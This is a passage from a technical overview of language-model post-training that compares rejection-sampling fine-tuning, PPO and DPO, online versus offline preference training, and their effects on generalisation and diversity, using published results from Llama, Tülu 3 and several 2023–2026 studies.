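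The reward models' scores are a poor measure of this progress. RFT used these models to select training answers, and PPO optimised their scores directly, so the scores were likely to be biased towards the resulting model. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and added GPT-4 as a more neutral judge. Human evaluators rated Llama 2-Chat less favourably than GPT-4 did. On a separate set of about 4,000 prompts, they preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% a tie. Excluding ties, Llama 2-Chat won 53%. Some of the gap between the human and GPT-4 results may come from the different prompts.

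Meta plotted V5 with and without PPO. Raschka, in *LLM Training*, compares the two points and concludes that a model with PPO in the final stage is better than one trained with RFT alone. That is true of these two models, but the one with PPO had also received more training, on at least another 100,000 answers that Meta sampled and scored. Touvron and colleagues describe no model that received a further round of RFT instead, with the same prompts and reward models and similar compute. Raschka would also have liked to see a model trained with PPO and no RFT.

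A further round of RFT could plausibly have helped. If rewards are normally distributed and fine-tuning copies its data perfectly, the first round of best-of-10 raises the average reward by 1.5 standard deviations, the second by 1.0, the fifth by 0.5 and a sixth by roughly the same. Real gains would be smaller, but this calculation gives no reason to think that RFT had stopped helping by V5. So any additional training against the reward models might have produced some or all of the improvement at the last step.

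The earlier gains can't be credited to RFT alone either, because later versions were also trained with more labels and better reward models, which would have helped PPO as well. Meta's results show that RFT with fresh labels can improve a chat model substantially, but they don't show that PPO would have been slower or worse at the same stage.

### Llama 3 without PPO

Meta used less RL in the next generation. In April 2024, it listed PPO among the methods behind the first Llama 3 models. In July, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on the Llama 3.1 models, described a procedure based on SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. Meta ran several rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO. Rejection sampling supplied answers for the SFT stage, typically the best of 10 to 30 per prompt. If scores are normally distributed, the best answer would score 1.5 to 2.0 standard deviations above the median.

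Meta said it avoided more complex RL algorithms because they "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". This engineering reason leaves open whether PPO would have produced a better model. Still, Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model without PPO and judged it comparable to GPT-4 on many tasks, so developers at that time did not need PPO to produce a leading chat model. They did still need preference labels and a way to select good answers.

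Meta used its largest Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, as it had with Llama 2. The published results for the smaller Llama 3 models therefore also reflect some learning from a stronger model.

### Tülu 3's scores after each stage

Meta's reports compare finished models more often than training stages. The Allen Institute for AI did its own post-training of the Llama 3.1 base models, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards.

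The SFT stage used 939,344 prompts. For DPO, the team collected 354,192 preference examples by comparing answers from its SFT model with answers from other models. It chose DPO because it was simpler than PPO and took less compute to experiment with. The final stage targeted mathematics and precise instruction following, and rewarded the model only when a program had verified its answer.

The table shows some of the results, with each cell giving the scores after SFT, DPO and RL, in that order. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MATH contains harder ones. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. AlpacaEval is the length-controlled version, and HumanEval measures pass@10 on programming problems.

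| Skill and benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| Math, MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Precise instructions, IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Chat, AlpacaEval | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Code, HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
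| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

(The average covers 12 benchmarks for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest, so it is comparable only within a column.)

RL appears to have added very little except in the largest model. Of the 4.5 points that the 8-billion-parameter model gained after SFT, DPO accounts for 4.1 and RL for 0.4. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points from DPO and nothing from RL. The 405-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points, 1.1 of them from RL. The table starts at SFT, so it doesn't show how much SFT added to the base model.

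However, the averages hide how uneven the gains from both stages are. DPO's gain is concentrated in chat. AlpacaEval alone accounts for 43% of the total for the smallest model and 54% for the 70-billion-parameter model. RL targeted three of the 12 benchmarks, and in the smallest model those three rose by 2.1 points on average while the other nine fell by 0.2. Averaging over all 12 makes a narrow stage look weak even when it improves the benchmarks it targets.

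At 8 billion parameters, the model trained with SFT alone scored highest on safety and HumanEval, and both later stages lowered the safety score. Developers who care most about one skill can check that skill's row before deciding which stages to run.

The largest model's MATH scores are the oddest in the table. DPO lowered the score by 3.5 points and RL then raised it by 7.4, for a net gain of 3.9 points over the SFT model. Nearly half of RL's gain made up for the loss under DPO, so comparing only the last two checkpoints would make the progress since SFT look nearly twice as large as it was.

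Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models are another useful comparison, because they start from the same base models but had no RL stage of this kind. They average 62.9, 74.1 and 79.0 on the Tülu 3 benchmarks at the three sizes. Tülu 3 was already ahead of them after DPO at every size, so its RL stage can't explain the lead. However, Lambert and colleagues used these benchmarks to guide their choices of data and methods, which gave their models an advantage over Meta's. To check for this problem, they also set aside a second group of benchmarks that they did not look at during development.

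### Why a stage's credit depends on its place

The institute again used SFT, DPO and RL, in that order, for its Olmo 3 models in 2025. A fixed order makes it hard to judge how much each stage contributes when the stages teach some of the same things.

In Tülu 3, the stages before RL clearly trained on some of the same skills as RL. About 36% of the SFT prompts were math problems, and about 35,000 more math prompts were available for DPO. RL then trained on math again. The team also made 65,530 prompts with checkable constraints, which it reserved for DPO and RL.

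For example, suppose an SFT model solves 40 of 100 test problems. DPO alone would let it solve 30 more, and RL alone 25 more, but 20 problems are in both groups. Together the two stages add 30 + 25 − 20 = 35 problems, so the final model solves 75, whichever stage comes first.

| Order | After SFT | After the next stage | After the last stage | Credit to DPO | Credit to RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
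| DPO, then RL | 40 | 70 | 75 | 30 | 5 |
| RL, then DPO | 40 | 65 | 75 | 10 | 25 |

RL gets credit for five problems if it runs after DPO and 25 if it runs before, although the method and data are the same and the finished model is equally good. Averaging over the two orders gives DPO 20 and RL 15, but the average isn't useful by itself for practical decisions. A developer deciding whether to add RL after DPO needs to know the gain of five problems, while one choosing between the methods needs to compare DPO's score of 70 with RL's 65. The second comparison requires a model trained with RL straight after SFT, which Tülu 3's stage-by-stage tables don't include.

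In the table, the last stage looks worse than it would alone, but it can look better when it depends on an earlier stage. Suppose RL alone would achieve nothing on a certain kind of problem because the base model never solves it. SFT brings the success rate to 5%, and RL then raises it to 50%. Going by the scores after each stage, SFT contributes 5 points and RL 45, even though RL's gain depended on SFT.

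RL's contribution is also harder to measure when scores are near the top of a benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model solved 93.5% of GSM8K after DPO, and RL did not raise the score. The smallest model solved 84.3% after DPO, and RL added 3.3 points. RL may have been less useful to the larger model, or too few of the problems left after DPO may have been solvable for a gain to show.

The same difficulty affects the final step in Llama 2. PPO came after several rounds of RFT with the same kind of reward, so RFT had probably already produced some of the gains PPO would have made from the SFT model, which would make PPO look weaker than it is. But without an extra round of RFT for comparison, PPO may also be credited with improvements that further training of either kind might have produced. Meta's published results are not enough to tell which bias is larger.

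## PPO against DPO on the same preference data

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples, so comparing it with PPO on the same preference labels shows what a developer gains from those two extra steps. The methods tied in AlpacaFarm's simulation. Larger comparisons in 2024 mostly put PPO ahead, but its average lead across a broad set of benchmarks was less than one point. The choice of preference dataset changed the average score on those benchmarks by more than six points. Much of PPO's lead seems to come from training on new samples, which the DPO loss can use too.

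### From the RL objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the optimum of KL-regularised RL:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

RL begins with a reward r and searches for π*. Rafailov and colleagues went the other way and solved the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and its probabilities reveal that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The constant is a problem, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain β · log Z(x), so it cancels:

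P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β · log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The last step replaces π* with π, the model in training, and fits its weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The DPO loss is the average of −log P over the labels. This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with β times the log ratio in place of the reward model's score.

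The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows that the reward can be recovered from the probabilities, up to a constant. The log ratios between the optimum at β = 1 and the reference model are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. These are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z, which is 0.56.

For each pair, DPO training moves the weights along

β · σ(−m) · (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x))

where m is the preferred answer's lead in implied reward. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect, because σ(−m) is then close to zero.

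The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 2%, and training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, although the model now gives the preferred answer half as often. The 2.9 percentage points of probability that the pair lost have gone to other answers, and the loss has no term that controls which ones.

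### Answers that no label covers

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO has a basic weakness. They prove that any policy PPO can reach from a set of labels also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

Their example has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two with probability 0.5 each and never gives the third. The preference data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If the new model gives these two answers with probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum whenever b is zero. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the minimum loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. KL-regularised RL can't produce this model, because the reference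 model never gives the third answer.

The proof depends on that exact zero, but real language models give every answer some probability. Suppose the reference model gives the third answer 1% of the time and the other two 49.5% each. At β = 0.1, Xu and colleagues' default, the same 10–90 split is optimal for PPO if the reward model scores the third answer just 0.61 points above the first. The label carries no information about the third answer, so reward-model training may well produce such an error.

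The two methods still train on different answers. PPO samples from the current model, so if the third answer becomes common, PPO will sample it and the KL penalty will apply to it. DPO computes log ratios only for answers in the dataset. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from making them common.

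### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons between assistant answers. They scored the results with a separate reward model not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 also compared PPO and DPO on 100 prompts, preferring PPO on 42 and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. A split at least this uneven would arise about 20% of the time if the two were equally good. Human evaluators favoured PPO by 45 to 29, with 26 ties, so PPO is probably better here, but not by much.

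The team also tried repeated DPO, in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model labels them and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. This scored 0.678, which closes 63% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. By this measure, most of PPO's advantage came from using a reward model and new samples, which can also be done with the DPO loss.

A second dataset, SafeRLHF, labels answers for helpfulness and safety. DPO's results on it depended strongly on the starting model, as the table shows. Higher is better in both columns, and helpfulness is relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

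| Model | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca's general demonstrations | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO from that model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO after the same further SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Repeated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

DPO did poorly when it started from the general SFT model, whose answers are unlike those in SafeRLHF. Further SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points and PPO's by 0.1. Dropping pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe also raised DPO's safety rate, to 95.8%, but made the model less helpful. Repeated DPO on new samples solved the safety problem but not the helpfulness problem, so new samples don't account for all of PPO's lead on this dataset.

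### Code, and the settings that PPO needed

The largest gaps appeared on programming problems. The table shows pass@5 for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, which sorts its problems into introductory, interview and competition levels. Each of the last three rows adds one setting to the row above it.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
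| Repeated DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The results from the basic version of PPO alone would suggest that PPO damages the model and that DPO is clearly better. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread, so the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. The basic batch size of 64 made updates noisy, and larger batches brought the biggest gains after normalisation. With the last setting, the reference model slowly follows the model in training instead of staying fixed.

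That last setting also changes the objective. The derivation of DPO assumes a fixed reference model, so the best PPO run could move further from the SFT model than the shared objective allows. On dialogue, the settings made little difference. Basic PPO scored 0.706 and the full version 0.718, both well ahead of DPO.

The code results don't show much about preference labels, because PPO's reward came from test cases. A program scored 10 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. For repeated DPO, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and labeled them with the same tests. If all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. On hard problems, DPO therefore trained on solutions the model would hardly ever have written itself, while PPO trained only on the model's own attempts, for up to 16 passes over the problems.

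The distance between the data and the model seems to explain much of DPO's trouble with code. With the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS, DPO averaged 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. PPO went from 13.8% to 15.1%. On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, the researchers trained a model with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and it solved nothing and wrote meaningless fragments. When each model could submit ten programs chosen from 1,000 samples, SFT solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO solved 22.4%.

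The paper's summary that PPO surpasses other methods in all cases is a little too strong. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored slightly below SFT at all three difficulty levels of APPS. PPO beat SFT at 13 billion parameters, and by a larger margin at 34 billion. A stronger model solves more problems during training, so PPO has more successes to reinforce.

### The algorithm's share and the data's share

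Xu and colleagues compared algorithms on a few datasets. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts, so readers can compare the sizes of their effects. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, and averaged scores over six benchmark categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

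They trained models with both algorithms on five datasets. DPO used each dataset's pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and sampled answers to the same prompts. Unlike in AlpacaFarm, PPO had no extra prompts, so the two runs differ only in the loss and in PPO's use of new, scored samples.

| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by users) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
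| StackExchange (votes on forum answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF (choices by paid labellers) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant. But switching from the worst dataset to the best added 6.3 points with either algorithm, and DPO on the best dataset beat PPO on each of the other four.

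The next table puts all the effects on the same scale.

| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, using DPO | +9.5 |
| Worst to best of the five datasets above | +6.3 |
| Second-best to best of the five | +2.6 with DPO, +3.5 with PPO |
| Rating UltraFeedback's answers on separate aspects instead of overall, using DPO | +0.7 |
| PPO instead of DPO | +0.7 |
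| A 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion one, both trained on UltraFeedback | +0.6 |
| More math and coding prompts for PPO | −0.3 to −0.7 |

The largest numbers overstate the importance of data, because a researcher can widen a range as much as they like by including a bad dataset. Chatbot Arena did badly mainly because training on its users' votes made the model much less safe. The row on UltraFeedback's ratings is a fairer comparison, because it keeps the prompts and the pool of answers the same and changes only how the ratings determine which answer counts as better. That change helped as much as replacing DPO with PPO, and it needs almost no extra compute during training.

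On UltraFeedback, DPO gained 4.2 points over SFT and PPO gained 5.4, so DPO achieved 78% of PPO's gain without any sampling. Averaged over the five datasets, PPO led DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed it by 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO's safety score fell less than DPO's. In coding, DPO averaged 1.6 points below the SFT model and PPO 1.3 above it, so DPO's decline accounts for more than half of PPO's lead. That decline fits the concern about DPO drifting toward answers that its labels don't cover.

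Better reward models improved PPO only slightly. On the benchmarks that require long answers, picking the best of 16 SFT samples improved scores by 5.8 points with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model and by 10.3 with the larger one. Switching from the smaller model to the larger one raised PPO's overall average by only 0.6 points, mostly through gains in grade-school math. Hou and colleagues saw the same pattern. The algorithm's share of the gain might therefore be larger if PPO used its reward model better.

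The choice of prompts mattered when the goal was a single skill. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%, compared with 58% for the best run on UltraFeedback prompts. DPO can't use unlabelled prompts like these, so a developer with many prompts and few labels has a stronger reason to choose PPO than its 0.7-point average advantage.

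Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the newer Llama 3 8B. They describe DPO as better there, but their table mostly shows the opposite. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. PPO did worse than DPO only when they added the math and coding prompts, which lowered its average to 58.9.

### Why new samples should not help, and do

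PPO's lead is small on average but still puzzling, because its reward model learns about people's preferences only from the labels that DPO also uses. When PPO samples a new answer, the reward model scores it without human input. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, states that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any, so PPO's samples contain no human judgements beyond those in the labels.

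Researchers can use online DPO to separate the effect of sampling from that of PPO's loss. In the version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a developer samples several answers per prompt from the current model, scores them with a reward model, and applies the DPO loss to the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The developer then repeats the process with new samples. Online DPO needs a reward model, as PPO does, but no value function. Ordinary DPO is the offline version, which trains on a fixed dataset.

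Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training with IPO, a close relative of DPO, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). The IPO loss pushes the gap between the two log ratios toward a fixed target, whereas the DPO loss always favours a wider gap. Following Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a large "gold" preference model in place of people and compared the two versions at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same KL. They tuned only the offline version on each dataset, so the comparison favoured offline training if anything.

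In their most informative experiment, they saved every pair the online run had generated, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the pairs did little better than the ordinary offline dataset on most tasks, although the answers and labels were the same as in the online run. So the variety of answers can't explain the gap. Shuffling destroys the match between each pair and the model that trains on it. A little shuffling did no harm, so the samples can be slightly out of date.

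Better answers didn't close the gap either. When the team built an offline dataset entirely from the finished online model's answers, which were much better than the SFT model's, offline training barely improved on SFT. Datasets worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, the starting point for training. This counts against the common shortcut of applying DPO to pairs written by much stronger models.

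Tang and colleagues also found that the online models wrote better answers than the offline models but were worse at ranking answers. Used as classifiers, the online models ranked less than half of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the offline models ranked 60–70% correctly. The probability of the preferred answers fell in every run, most of all in offline training. Offline training often widened the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers by making both less likely, as in the example with the 2% probabilities.

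The gap narrowed only slowly as the team scaled the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and a preference model judged the results, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a modern chat model. The shuffling result is more likely to carry over, because it compares the same pairs in two orders.

### When fresh samples matter

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that the value of on-policy data depends on how likely the reference model already is to produce the best answers. They gave language models artificial tasks in which preference depended only on an answer's length. In one task, the shortest answer was best, and the reference model seldom wrote very short answers. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference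 model already produced often.

They then varied how many answers PPO sampled before sampling again from the updated model, while keeping the size of each update the same. With larger batches, later updates used staler answers. Fresher answers clearly helped when the model had to learn to write short ones, but made little difference when the average length was best. They helped even more when the researchers skewed the preference data away from the reference model's own answers. On AlpacaFarm's instructions, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, fresher answers again gave a higher gold reward.

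This explains why studies disagree about DPO. If the SFT model already gives good answers often, the labelled pairs will include them, and offline training can make them more common. If good answers are rare, the model has to improve in steps, and each step produces answers that the original pairs don't cover.

Fresh samples can also be used for more than one update. PPO did about as well with eight updates per set of samples as with one. RFT on best-of-n picks improved with two updates but got worse with many more, probably because imitating old samples pulls the model back toward the version that generated them.

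Tajwar and colleagues distinguish on-policy sampling from what they call the negative gradient, in which the loss actively lowers the probability of bad answers. PPO and DPO both do this, but RFT and AlpacaFarm's binary FeedME, which ignores the rejected answers, do not. They find that on-policy sampling and the negative gradient each help, and that their benefits add up. AlpacaFarm's simulated results fit this well, because DPO's win rate was about ten points higher than FeedME's with the same pairs and no new samples. So much of the gain people credit to RL may come from learning from bad answers, which doesn't require RL.

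### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Neither study explains why a reward model can guide the policy to better answers than the labels could directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first proves that it can't under ideal conditions. If reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, then training a reward model and running KL-regularised RL against it gives the same policy as DPO, however many labels there are and whichever answers they cover. Reward-model training finds the reward function that makes the labels most likely, and RL then finds the optimal policy for it. DPO maximises the same likelihood by searching directly over policies that are optimal for some reward function.

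They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of open models. Online and offline DPO used the same loss and settings. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same labels. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the labels. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels.

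The researchers tested several explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO trains for longer | Same number of updates for both | The gap remained |
| Online methods control the distance from the reference model better | Same regularisation for both | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly three times as many prompts for online DPO | Almost no further gain |
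| Reward models make better use of varied data | Pairs written only by the SFT model, with GPT-4o as labeller | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO model |

In the last test, however, offline DPO did about as well as a first round of online DPO from the same starting point when all the labelled pairs came from the SFT model. The original human labels covered answers from many different models, so some of the 10-to-12-point gap may reflect a mismatch between those answers and the SFT model, as Tang and colleagues found, rather than an advantage of having a reward model. But a mismatch at the start can't explain why a second round, starting from the DPO model, helped again. That round produced new answers that only the reward model had judged.

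Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model gives one score to a finished answer, while a policy has to assign the right probability to every token, which depends on how good the possible continuations are after that token. When they trained a reward model that computed its score from token probabilities, as DPO does implicitly, it predicted held-out preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model of the same size and was worse at picking the best of n samples.

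A limited number of labels may be enough to learn a simple reward well but not to learn the policy directly. In that case, RL searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies that fit the labels. On this account, RL uses computation to turn a simple rule for judging answers into a policy for writing them, and adds no information about preferences.

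Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its samples nearly as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and the team tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, which require little planning, online DPO added at most about one point to offline DPO. In the other case, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words follow those of a reference summary. To compute this, a reward model must in effect reproduce the reference summary, which is also all a policy would have to do to get the top score. Online DPO added nothing here, although there was room to improve, since an extra epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

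Both results fit the hypothesis, but they could have other explanations. Good two-word summaries may already be common among the SFT model's samples, and Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh data helps little in that case. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. A more distinctive prediction is that the gap should disappear once there are enough labels to learn the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this in the summarisation data, which they attribute to having far too few labels.

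### Between online and offline

Developers can also sample from the model occasionally. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline method becomes in effect an online one if its dataset keeps being refreshed. Even a single round of sampling can produce pairs close to what the starting model would write. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents this way, because online RL is expensive when each sample involves a long series of searches. It had the SFT model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and ran DPO on about 21,000 such pairs. Tang and colleagues' evidence suggests that this should recover part of the benefit of online training, but not the part that comes from sampling again after the model has improved.

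*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and found a gap much like the one for summaries. Online DPO had the higher win rate against the original model on all five measures, by an average of 9.8 points. But offline SFT on preferred images did much better than online SFT. The online images came from a faster, lower-quality sampling process, so online SFT imitated worse examples than the dataset already contained. DPO could still learn from the difference between a better and a worse image, even when neither was very good.

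## Generalisation and diversity after SFT, best-of-n and PPO

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on prompts like those in their training data, and judges saw one answer per prompt. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, also tested SFT, best-of-n and PPO on less familiar prompts and measured how varied the answers were. PPO beat SFT on every test set, but its lead clearly grew on only one as the prompts moved further from the training data. PPO's summaries were also far less varied, which is a drawback for some uses but not others.

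### Two tasks and three methods

For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on TL;DR, a dataset of about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between pairs of summaries, then used it for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO with a KL coefficient β of 0.05. For instruction following, they used already trained SFT, PPO and reward models from AlpacaFarm.

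| Task | Test prompts like the training data | Less familiar test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts | News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail |
| Instruction following | New instructions generated in the same way as AlpacaFarm's | AlpacaEval, a mix of public instruction datasets; Sequential Instructions, which ask for several linked steps |

GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. People wrote the reference summaries, and text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers to the instructions. The generalisation gap is the win rate on familiar prompts minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. For the summarisation models, the team chose learning rates using only data similar to the training data, so the news articles did not influence training.

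### PPO's lead on unfamiliar prompts

Kirk and colleagues show the win rates as bar charts without printed values, but they describe the rankings and gaps:

| Test set | Ranking | Drop from familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Best-of-16, PPO, SFT | |
| News articles | Best-of-16, PPO, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm-style instructions | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | |
| AlpacaEval | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
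| Sequential Instructions | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for PPO |

PPO's and best-of-16's win rates against SFT were both about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. Because both methods show this small increase, it probably comes from the reward model. The paper's claim that PPO generalises better as prompts become less familiar therefore rests mainly on the Sequential Instructions result. Length may explain part of that result, because an instruction with several steps needs a longer answer, and AlpacaFarm's PPO model wrote answers more than twice as long as its SFT model's.

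Best-of-16 had the same generalisation gap as SFT on summaries. The reward model predicted 75.8% of human choices on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles, where human labellers also agree with each other less often. It therefore ranked news summaries almost as well as Reddit ones, and best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model generated worse summaries there.

A small human check casts some doubt on the news results. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO summary to the reference six times and the SFT summary twice, but human labellers gave both models a win rate of 30%. The sample is too small to overturn the ranking of PPO above SFT.

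Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the move from Reddit to news with newer base models. GPT-5-nano judged the summaries against the references. All the models in this table learned from Reddit data only:

| Base model and method | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
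| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, SFT | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, PPO | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, GRPO | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |

The base model affected how GRPO's lead over SFT changed from Reddit to news. The lead grew from 3 points to 23 with Llama but shrank from 8 points to 4 with OLMo.

SFT examples that better matched the test domain helped Llama about as much as RL did. When Karouzos and colleagues added news articles to the SFT data, SFT alone reached 57.3% on news, close to the 58.8% that GRPO reached without those articles. SFT on news summaries written by a larger model reached 83.4%, compared with 80.2% for GRPO trained on the same synthetic data. However, training on this synthetic data caused mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving much the same answer.

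### Two kinds of diversity

Answers can lack variety in two ways. A model may repeat itself when it gets the same prompt several times, or it may give similar answers to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1 and measured both:

Diversity for one prompt = the average over prompts of D(the 16 answers to that prompt)

Diversity across prompts = D(the first answer to each of the 500 prompts)

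Here D is one of three measures. The first, for wording, is the number of distinct sequences of one to five words in a set of answers, divided by the number expected for that amount of text. The second, for meaning, is one minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The third, for logic, uses a language model to check pairs of sentences, and is higher when more pairs contradict each other and fewer contain a sentence that follows from the other.

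With LLaMA, PPO's summaries of a single post were much less varied than SFT's in wording and meaning, but not in logic. Kirk and colleagues print exact values for OPT, an older family of models. This table is for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| | SFT | PPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | Not reported |
| One prompt, meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | Not reported |
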